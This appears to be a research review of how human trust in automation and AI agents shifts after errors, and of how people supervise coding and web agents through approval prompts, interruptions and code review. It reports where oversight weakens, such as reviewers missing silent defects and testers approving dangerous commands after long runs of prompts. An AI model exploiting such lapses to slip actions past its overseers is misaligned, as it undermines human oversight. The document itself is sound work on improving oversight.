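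The table also shows *outcome bias*, in which people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer, but only by 3.7 if they kept the right one (*d* = 0.36). The comparison is imperfect because participants chose whether to follow the aid, so a bad outcome also meant that the aid had misled them. Good outcomes did not raise trust comparably, since the difference between +1.9 and +1.6 was not significant.

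For someone supervising an agent, this would mean that an error she catches in time reduces her trust less than one that gets through. Some difference is justified, because an error that gets through is also evidence that her checks are weaker, or the damage greater, than she thought. But both errors are equally good evidence of how often the agent goes wrong. An overseer who gives too little weight to the errors she catches will probably be slow to tighten control, and may then tighten it abruptly after the first error that does damage.

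Good advice also raised trust more when participants had been wrong on their own (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2 points; *d* = 0.53). The evidence was weaker that bad advice lowered trust more when they could do the task themselves (5.0 points) than when they could not (4.2 points; *p* = 0.07).

### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe these changes with a Beta distribution, the same tool that a Bayesian overseer would use to estimate an error rate. They keep a count α for successes and a count β for failures, and predicted trust is

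α/(α + β).

Each success adds *w_s* to α and each failure adds *w_f* to β. The two weights can differ from each other and from person to person, whereas an ordinary Bayesian estimate would set both to 1.

If someone starts at (1, 1), with *w_s* = 1 and *w_f* = 3, nine successes bring the counts to (10, 1) and trust to 0.91. One failure then makes the counts (10, 4), and trust falls to 0.71. Returning to 0.91 requires α = 40, or 30 more successes. With equal weights, the same failure would have lowered trust to 0.83, and ten successes would have repaired it. The ratio of the weights therefore measures only the imbalance beyond what an unbiased observer would show.

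Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones' threat alerts were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. To predict one person's trust, the model used the data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings, and one further rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, another existing model. For most participants, *w_f* was larger than *w_s*. The model did not fit some participants, whom Guo and Yang describe as "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

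Whether unequal weights are an error depends on what trust is for. If the system succeeds with probability *r*, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r w_s*/(*r w_s* + (1 − *r*)*w_f*).

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in a system that is 90 percent reliable settles at 0.75. This underestimates the system's reliability, and more experience with the system will not correct the error.

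The same weights can be exactly right for deciding whether to rely on the system. If a success gains $1 and a failure loses $3, relying on the system makes money on average when *r* is above 75 percent. Long-run trust passes 0.5 at the same point, so a person who relies on the system whenever her trust is above 0.5 will make the right choice without calculating anything. This rule fails if she mistakes her trust for an estimate of reliability and then adjusts for the larger loss from failure, which her trust already reflects. It also fails when stakes vary. A weight of 3 may suit a wrong edit that takes an hour to undo, but it is far too low for a deleted database and too high for a formatting slip.

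Trust ratings cannot show which of these things people are doing, because a rating may mix an estimate of reliability with an attitude to the consequences. Participants in the drone study also rated how reliable they thought the drones were, which might help separate the two, but Guo and Yang modelled only the trust ratings.

Negativity bias differs between people. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm of robots that searched for survivors. About a third were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, while 8 percent showed the opposite pattern. The remaining 59 percent had no clear tendency on the measure that defined the groups. Williams and colleagues call them ambivalent, though I would not read too much into that label.

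 In the model fitted to this group, poor performance still moved trust nearly three times as strongly as good performance did.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

A drop in trust matters most if it changes what people do. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that this preference grows when people see how the algorithm performs. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts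 or the model's for ten new students.

In all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline passenger task. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies, whereas seeing a human err significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

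Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline study with 1,036 people because some of their similar earlier studies had produced weaker results. The effect held, but it was much smaller online than in the laboratory. Their test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model in the first study, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 in the two online airline studies.

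The admissions model also differed from a good agent that makes a single mistake. Its forecasts missed by about 22 percentiles on average and were close enough to earn the bonus less than a fifth of the time. Participants therefore saw it miss often and may have concluded, correctly, that it was worse than they had expected, but they were wrong to switch to even less accurate forecasts.

Participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Overseers usually have options between relying on an agent fully and not using it at all, so an all-or-nothing choice probably overstates how often they would give up on an agent after an error.

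People can also react too little to a poor record. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what that chance was worth to them.

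Participants bid an average of $0.27 to use the tool after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At the error rates they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth an expected $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. After one error, people bid 18 cents less than the expected reward, but four more errors lowered their bids by only 6 cents, while the expected reward fell by 20. Some of the gap between bids and expected rewards may reflect caution about money or doubts about the prompts participants had to write themselves.

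Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than errors on hard ones, because failing at something easy looks stranger. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could well be chance (*p* = 0.16). An error on an easy task can be a useful warning to an overseer that the agent's abilities don't follow human intuitions, but the participants did not clearly treat it as one.

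### How long the effect lasts

Trust in a robot seems to recover fairly easily after one failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet $2 on either a coin flip or a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. After betting, each person watched a video in which the robot failed, failed and then succeeded, or succeeded straight away. They then watched two videos of successes, placing a new bet before each. Violette and colleagues combined each bet with the person's stated confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

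The score fell by 3.4 points when the robot failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 when it froze. If the robot recovered and finished the task within the same video, the failure did not detectably lower the score. After the two further successes, 95 percent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored slightly lower on average, at 3.9 compared with 4.6 for everyone else. Some gap is reasonable, since they had seen one fewer success.

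To bet on the robot rather than a coin, a person only has to believe that it will succeed more than half the time. An overseer who starts checking at an error rate of 2.5 percent has to believe that the agent will succeed more than 97.5 percent of the time to leave it unchecked. The experiment cannot show whether two successes would restore that much confidence.

The robot's wrong choices lowered trust less than its clumsiness did, although the evidence for differences between types of failure was weak after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.068). Throwing away a stapler instead of the bottle lowered trust by 0.7 points. Throwing away a reusable thermos did not lower it, partly because 42 percent of those who saw this counted it as a success. Software agents can also carry out the wrong action competently, as in the wrong production edit on task 41, which a hurried user might have taken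 for a success.

A run of surprising errors lowers trust for longer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, along with the system's confidence in each. Participants decided whether each answer was correct and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. In the control group, the system was wrong 30 percent of the time, but its confidence was lower when it was wrong, and bets rose as people learned to interpret the confidence levels. Another group saw five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions. From then on they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and their bets did not recover over the remaining 45 questions.

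Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. Average bets after question 40 were as follows.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet (cents) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.8 |

A single such answer had no significant effect, which fits the quick recovery in the robot study. The first five caused most of the damage, and later errors did not lower bets further. The two experiments also differ in what followed the errors. The robot succeeded twice in a row, whereas the question-answering system went back to being wrong 30 percent of the time, so its users never saw an error-free run.

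Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had confidently wrong answers, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spillover is sensible if the same system produces both types of answer. An overseer who reacts this way after an agent fails on configuration files would check all of its work more closely, especially configuration files.

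### Reported trust and actual intervention

Bets and bids are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but none of these participants could stop a machine while it was working. A few experiments have recorded both trust and the use of manual control. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found a strong correlation between the two in a simulated process plant. Operators used automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, so trust makes operators less likely to notice the errors that should lower it.

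Whether operators use automation depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine, because the alternative is usually to do the work themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a 1992 thesis, tracked operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their use of automatic control across four experiments. Later work, summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to take over when it doesn't.

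One of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues shows that self-confidence can affect whether people choose a model's forecasts over their own, even when their confidence in the model is about the same. Some participants had an easy target, earning a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants with stricter targets (3.2 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) and about equally confident in the model, but they chose the model less often. An observer who saw only their choices might wrongly conclude that they trusted the model less.

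Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, measured trust and interruptions in only 11 participants. Each had to keep a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded on 96 percent of attempts when its path was clear and on 75 percent when an obstacle was in the way. On each trial, participants could let the robot work or interrupt and steer it with a joystick, and afterward they rated their trust on an 11-point scale.

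Average trust was 7.4 after a success and 6.6 after a failure. In the model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to the data, this difference hardly affects interruptions. For someone who scores 85 percent on the tracking task, the chance of interrupting the robot near an obstacle is about 10 percent at a trust of 7.4 and 12 percent at 6.6. With a clear path, it is below 1 percent at either level. The difficulty of the attempt therefore mattered far more than the drop in trust that a failure caused. The chance of an interruption near an obstacle also rises to about 14 percent if the tracking score falls to 75 percent, which Mangalindan and Srivastava take as a sign that the person is watching the robot more.

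The team earned 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure and got nothing for an interruption, so interrupting made sense only if the chance of failure was above 43 percent. Near an obstacle the chance was 25 percent, so a general distrust of the robot did not justify interrupting it. Some interruptions may still have been wise, because participants could watch the robot through its cameras and might have seen an attempt going wrong.

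Trust was also lower after supervisors interrupted the robot. In the fitted model, a success raises a starting trust of 7.4 by about 0.2 points, a failure lowers it by 1.0, and the supervisor's own interruption lowers it by 0.7. Supervisors may have interrupted because they had already seen something worrying. A supervisor who takes over also never learns whether the robot would have succeeded, so needless interruptions can't restore her trust. This is a milder form of the hot-stove effect.

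Ratings can also change without a significant change in behaviour. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did, but the difference in bids was not significant. A drop in a trust survey after an incident is therefore weak evidence that anyone has started to supervise an agent differently.

### Professional supervisors

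Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and their mistakes cost them a few dollars at most. Professionals may have to answer for data lost because they missed an agent's error, or for delays because they halted a deployment without good reason. Low-stakes tasks cannot show which of these concerns would influence them more. Professionals may also differ from these participants in expertise. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which people with more knowledge of a subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. Experts may therefore take over sooner than the students did, sometimes without good reason.

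The experiments are also too short to test realistic error rates. If an aid failed on 1 percent of trials, about two thirds of 40-trial sessions would contain no failure. Researchers therefore use aids that fail on 10 to 50 percent of trials, or they insert failures at chosen points. Neither approach shows how people react to the first serious error after months of good work, when they may have stopped watching closely. Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, so they provide little evidence about whether distrust fades from one working day to the next. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

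Feedback may be the largest difference between these experiments and overseeing AI agents. In most of the tasks, participants learned almost immediately whether the automation had been right. A developer isn't told when her agent edits the wrong file, so an error can lower her trust only if she finds it.

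## Experiments in which people oversee coding agents

Two experiments from 2026 put people in this developer's position. In one, programmers reviewed code that an agent had written, and some of the errors stayed hidden unless the programmers found them. In the other, paid testers approved or refused commands that an agent asked to run. People who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions carefully. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

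### Scrutiny after a visible failure

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, failed visibly once and contained a silent defect once. A visible failure broke the automatic checks that came with the task, and a comment explained the problem, while a silent defect passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one silent defect, the agent was supposed to total each member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tried a charge with an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

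Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (*p* = 0.046). This fits the idea that a failure makes people check the next task more closely, and that a single success is enough to end the effect.

Overall, however, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before the visible failure in a round (38.9 percent) as after it (40 percent). If a failure briefly raised scrutiny, the catch rate should rise straight afterwards and then return to about 39 percent. It rose to 50 percent but then fell to 9 percent. Fading scrutiny doesn't explain why people who had seen a failure and then a success did so much worse than people who had seen no failure. Perhaps they concluded from the sequence that the checks expose the agent's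 mistakes, so code that passes must be fine, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

The 11 results after an intervening success came from only six people. Even if all 11 were independent, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate would run from 0.2 to 41 percent, which includes the rate before a failure. Different tasks also appeared at different points in the sequence, and their difficulty varied widely. Participants caught 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but 1 of 12 in a task about merging class times. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average catch rate (*p* = 0.020), though each average is based on 11 or 12 people.

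The "before" cases are also a poor baseline. Each participant saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, so everyone had seen a visible failure before the second round began. Every second-round defect counted as "before" a failure actually followed one, with at most one correct task in between. The published counts are also inconsistent by one, since 12 and 1 make 13 catches out of 35, or 37 percent rather than 40. The 40 percent and the *p*-value of a simpler test both fit 13 of 24, which would change little. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems about right.

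If scrutiny does lapse after one good result, it lapses much too early, because one correct task should hardly change an overseer's mind. In the earlier example, the overseer with the weaker prior needed 18 clean runs after an early error before her estimate fell back to her threshold.

People's accounts of their own behavior suggest a more durable effect than their catch rates do. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing the work over once the system was clearly doing a good job. Another said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". After the experiment, one programmer reported being suspicious of later outputs after noticing an obvious error. These accounts are good evidence that people notice failures and mean to respond, but not that they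 catch more errors as a result.

### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a catch. An overseer who uses her confidence to decide how closely to check would therefore get almost no warning that she had missed a defect.

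People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that gap must be time spent fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the others.

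Most of the misses happened even though participants had checked. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks. In 23 cases, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, although in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the test cases and automatic checks had passed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers who use software agents likewise treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

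An overseer can respond to an error by checking more and still miss the next one. The checks must be able to expose the kind of error the agent makes, and that takes skill. Self-rated beginners caught 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

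Participants improved most clearly between rounds, catching 10 of 36 silent defects in the first and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the two, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had performed, so people who had missed a defect could find out. Participants did not check more often afterwards, and went beyond the required checks in about 92 percent of cases in the first round and 91 percent in the second. But they recognised the defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent. It seems more likely that they became better at telling good code from bad than that they lowered their threshold for suspecting a defect. Confirming this would require knowing how often they "corrected" code that was already right, which Dissanayake and colleagues do not report.

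Telling overseers about a failure they hadn't noticed may therefore improve oversight more than an obvious failure does. The experiment can't establish this, because every participant received the feedback and had also had more practice by the second round. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well suggested "a trap in the questions". That lesson is as much about the experiment as about the agent, so it might not carry over to ordinary work. Another said that the tasks felt low stakes and didn't deserve much effort.

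### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment, in which 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. The command appeared partway through each session in place of an ordinary permission prompt, and it could not run even if the tester approved it.

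The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the auto mode classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. A tester had approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked, so both stopped 137. Neither stopped 110. The testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17 percent early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct experimental evidence so far that people scrutinise an agent less after a long run of uneventful approvals, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap, or how many testers fell into each group. Testers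 who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start, in which case they would have missed the command early on as well. Randomly assigning testers to an early or a late swap would have dealt with most of this problem.

The stakes were also low. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and some may have read the command and approved it because they assumed that a test could do no harm. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made testers more careful than usual, so 13.6 percent is at best a rough guide to what developers would catch in their own code. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because they were just as low at the start of a session, unless testers gradually realised that their approvals had no consequences.

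Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it designed the comparison and published the figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too wide for favourable presentation alone to explain. But a fair comparison also requires the rates at which the classifier and the testers blocked harmless actions, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. The post gives no matching figure for the testers. If they refused 3 percent of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, then refusing 5 percent of dangerous ones late in a session would mean that they could barely tell the two apart. The post still recommends that users review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes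 to production infrastructure.

After 50 uneventful prompts, an overseer can reasonably expect less trouble from the next one. With the weaker prior from the earlier example, she would lower her estimate of the error rate from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. That could justify reading fewer prompts, but hardly approving a clearly dangerous command after reading and understanding it. So if the decline is real, most of it probably comes from people who had stopped reading, or who read without taking much in.

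### Fatigue and learned trust

People might stop reading because of approval fatigue, which can set in even if they still think the agent is risky. They might also stop because they have seen the agent behave well and decided that it needs less supervision. One participant who tried the checkpoints designed by Zhou and colleagues described this learned trust by comparing the agent to a new employee. The participant would want to see intermediate steps at first, but might accept seeing only the end result once the employee had done the work correctly several times.

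In signal detection terms, learned trust raises the overseer's criterion for intervening, while fatigue mainly lowers her sensitivity. The distinction matters to agent designers because a user who has approved 50 similar commands out of learned trust might welcome a setting that automatically approves the next 50, but if she approved them out of fatigue, that setting would give the agent permissions she never meant to grant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and warns against treating them as evidence of what a user wants.

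Another explanation is that some people cut corners knowingly. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common formats. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hard-to-judge prompts can't directly explain why Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, but a user who has seen 50 prompts she couldn't assess may well have concluded that reading them is pointless.

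Neither experiment separates fatigue from trust as an explanation. In Anthropic's study, each prompt added to both the tester's workload and the agent's clean record, so fatigue and trust would have grown together. Dissanayake and colleagues found better oversight in the second half of their sessions, which suggests that people don't inevitably get worse as a session goes on. But their participants had only six tasks, and the feedback between rounds would have counteracted both fatigue and misplaced trust.

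A better experiment would separate the effect of the tester's workload from the effect of the agent's record. Every tester would handle 60 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. After those 60, a randomly chosen third would continue with the same agent, another third would take a break and then return to the same agent, and the rest would continue without a break but be told that a different, untested agent had taken over. A further group could see the original agent make a few errors early in the session.

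| Change before the dangerous prompt | If fatigue is the cause | If learned trust is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A break, same agent | Scrutiny recovers | Little change |
| An untried agent, no break | Little change | Scrutiny recovers |
| Early errors, many prompts | Scrutiny still declines | Scrutiny declines less |

The announcement of a new agent might make people more alert simply because it is new, so another group should see an equally noticeable but irrelevant message. The sessions should include odd-looking but harmless commands to measure false alarms, and testers should estimate the agent's error rate before the dangerous prompt. The agent must also behave the same way for everyone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) did this in a comparison of two interfaces. Each participant used both, and the agent took the same steps and made the same errors at the same times in each.

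About 105 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 17 and 5 percent. Anthropic had 1,053 testers, more than enough for such a design.

### Interfaces meant to help people find errors

If people miss errors because checking is tedious, a better interface should help. Zhou and colleagues found that spreading checks through a task cut the average time per check by 38 percent, because users only had to consider the most recent steps, but they did not measure missed errors. Two other groups tested whether people supervising web-browsing agents would find more mistakes with better interfaces.

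*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, participants used an agent whose interface lists its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find a youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

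The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52 percent with a linked text summary, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the errors were to spot. But participants' comments also suggest a weakness in the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

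In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original interface with a new one that combined the list with the full record of steps and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. Accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, and the detailed figures imply that the whole gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

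In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found much the same with a different design. Their system picks out the web pages that an agent relied on, highlights the relevant passages and lets the user browse them. Fourteen people each checked four correct and four wrong answers, using the system for half of the answers and ordinary source links for the rest. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds with the system and 168 without it. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with it and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the system and 4.8 without it. Both studies are too small to rule out a useful gain in detection, but the gains in speed and confidence were much clearer.

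Faster checking helps because it makes checking worthwhile at lower error rates. The added confidence is more of a problem, because overseers count every error they miss as a success. An overseer who catches 13 of every 24 errors would estimate an agent's 4 percent error rate at about 2.2 percent. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $100, the cost rule puts the threshold for checking at 3.7 percent, given the share of errors she catches. She should therefore keep checking this agent, but her estimate would lead her to stop.

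Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately adding friction at some points in oversight to slow users down and make them think. They also recommend that organisations rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. These measures address attention more directly than a better summary does, but none of the experiments described here tested them. Friction would also have to be selective, since frequent interruptions wear people down.

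Supervisors sometimes avoid harm without noticing the error. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people use websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, either alone or while supervising an agent. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for 4 and less often for 2. With pre-selected settings, the avoidance rate was 80 percent for supervisors and 33 percent for people working alone. Yet supervisors reported noticing fewer of the manipulations. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and some never saw the alternatives on the page.

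Supervisors did better largely because they intervened on weak evidence. Many stopped the task at the first unexpected behaviour, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. A low threshold can protect someone who doesn't understand exactly what is going wrong. But every task contained a manipulation, so the study couldn't measure how often supervisors would stop harmless runs.

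## Records of real use: when people approve, interrupt and override

Usage logs show how people supervise agents on their own projects, where a missed error can do real damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code to track how supervision changes as people gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran roughly 20 percent of their sessions on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

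### Approving more and interrupting more

A user who approves every action can stop a wrong edit by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approve, interrupting becomes her main way to stop one. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends as experienced users switching from vetting each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve actions manually and at another on auto-approve, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as the share of sessions on auto-approve rises from 20 to 40 percent, people would have to interrupt 1 percent of turns in manual sessions and 21 percent on auto-approve, which seems unlikely. Experienced users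 probably also attempt harder tasks, where Anthropic found more interruptions, or have learned to notice sooner when the agent is going wrong.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common reasons were as follows.

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
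| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent may lack context because the user left it out, not because the agent made a mistake. Another 19 percent of interruptions came from users who had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. A rising interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that people have become less tolerant of error.

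The trends also compare different groups of users. Anthropic's curves cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and were published on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Those who gave up after an early failure never reached 750 sessions, so the curves leave out some of the strongest reactions to errors. Experienced users' sessions also tend to be more recent, and the agent may have improved by then. Anthropic considers the gradual rise in auto-approve a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to their taste.

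Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to linking supervision with performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have become more tolerant as the agent improved, but the same drop would have occurred if they had kept stepping in at every error they noticed and the agent had made 39 percent fewer noticeable errors. To show that the threshold had moved, Anthropic would need to know how many errors staff noticed and let pass.

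People also supervise complex tasks less. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. If errors are more common on complex tasks, the cost rule would favour more checking there, unless each check also takes much more effort. Anthropic thinks it does, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But Anthropic could see only individual actions, so its figures may miss customers who review the finished work later.

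### Corrections after the agent has finished

People correct agents far more often by replying than by interrupting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. They pushed back after about 46 percent of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and interrupt.

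Developers who let the agent write virtually all of the code pushed back about as often as the others. They committed 65 percent of the agent's code, compared with 56 percent when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the difference could reflect better work by the agent or less scrutiny by the user.

People also push back when the agent has made no error, so pushback is not a count of its errors. Someone may reject sound code because seeing it made her realise she wanted something else. Anthropic reports that a Stanford group, which studied Claude conversations through a pilot programme for outside researchers, found that friction was common and often productive because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted.

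### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is probably true of some users, but the gap is smaller than it looks because a plan covers many actions. Someone who refuses 3 percent of prompts, each independently, would refuse at least one prompt in 39 percent of tasks that involve 16 prompts. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent has not started work, and they may only want a detail changed.

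The approval rate may be rising. Anthropic put it at 93 percent in March 2026, and the share of refused prompts appears to have more than halved by August. The agent may have improved, or users may have been reading the prompts less. The two figures might also cover different mixes of users.

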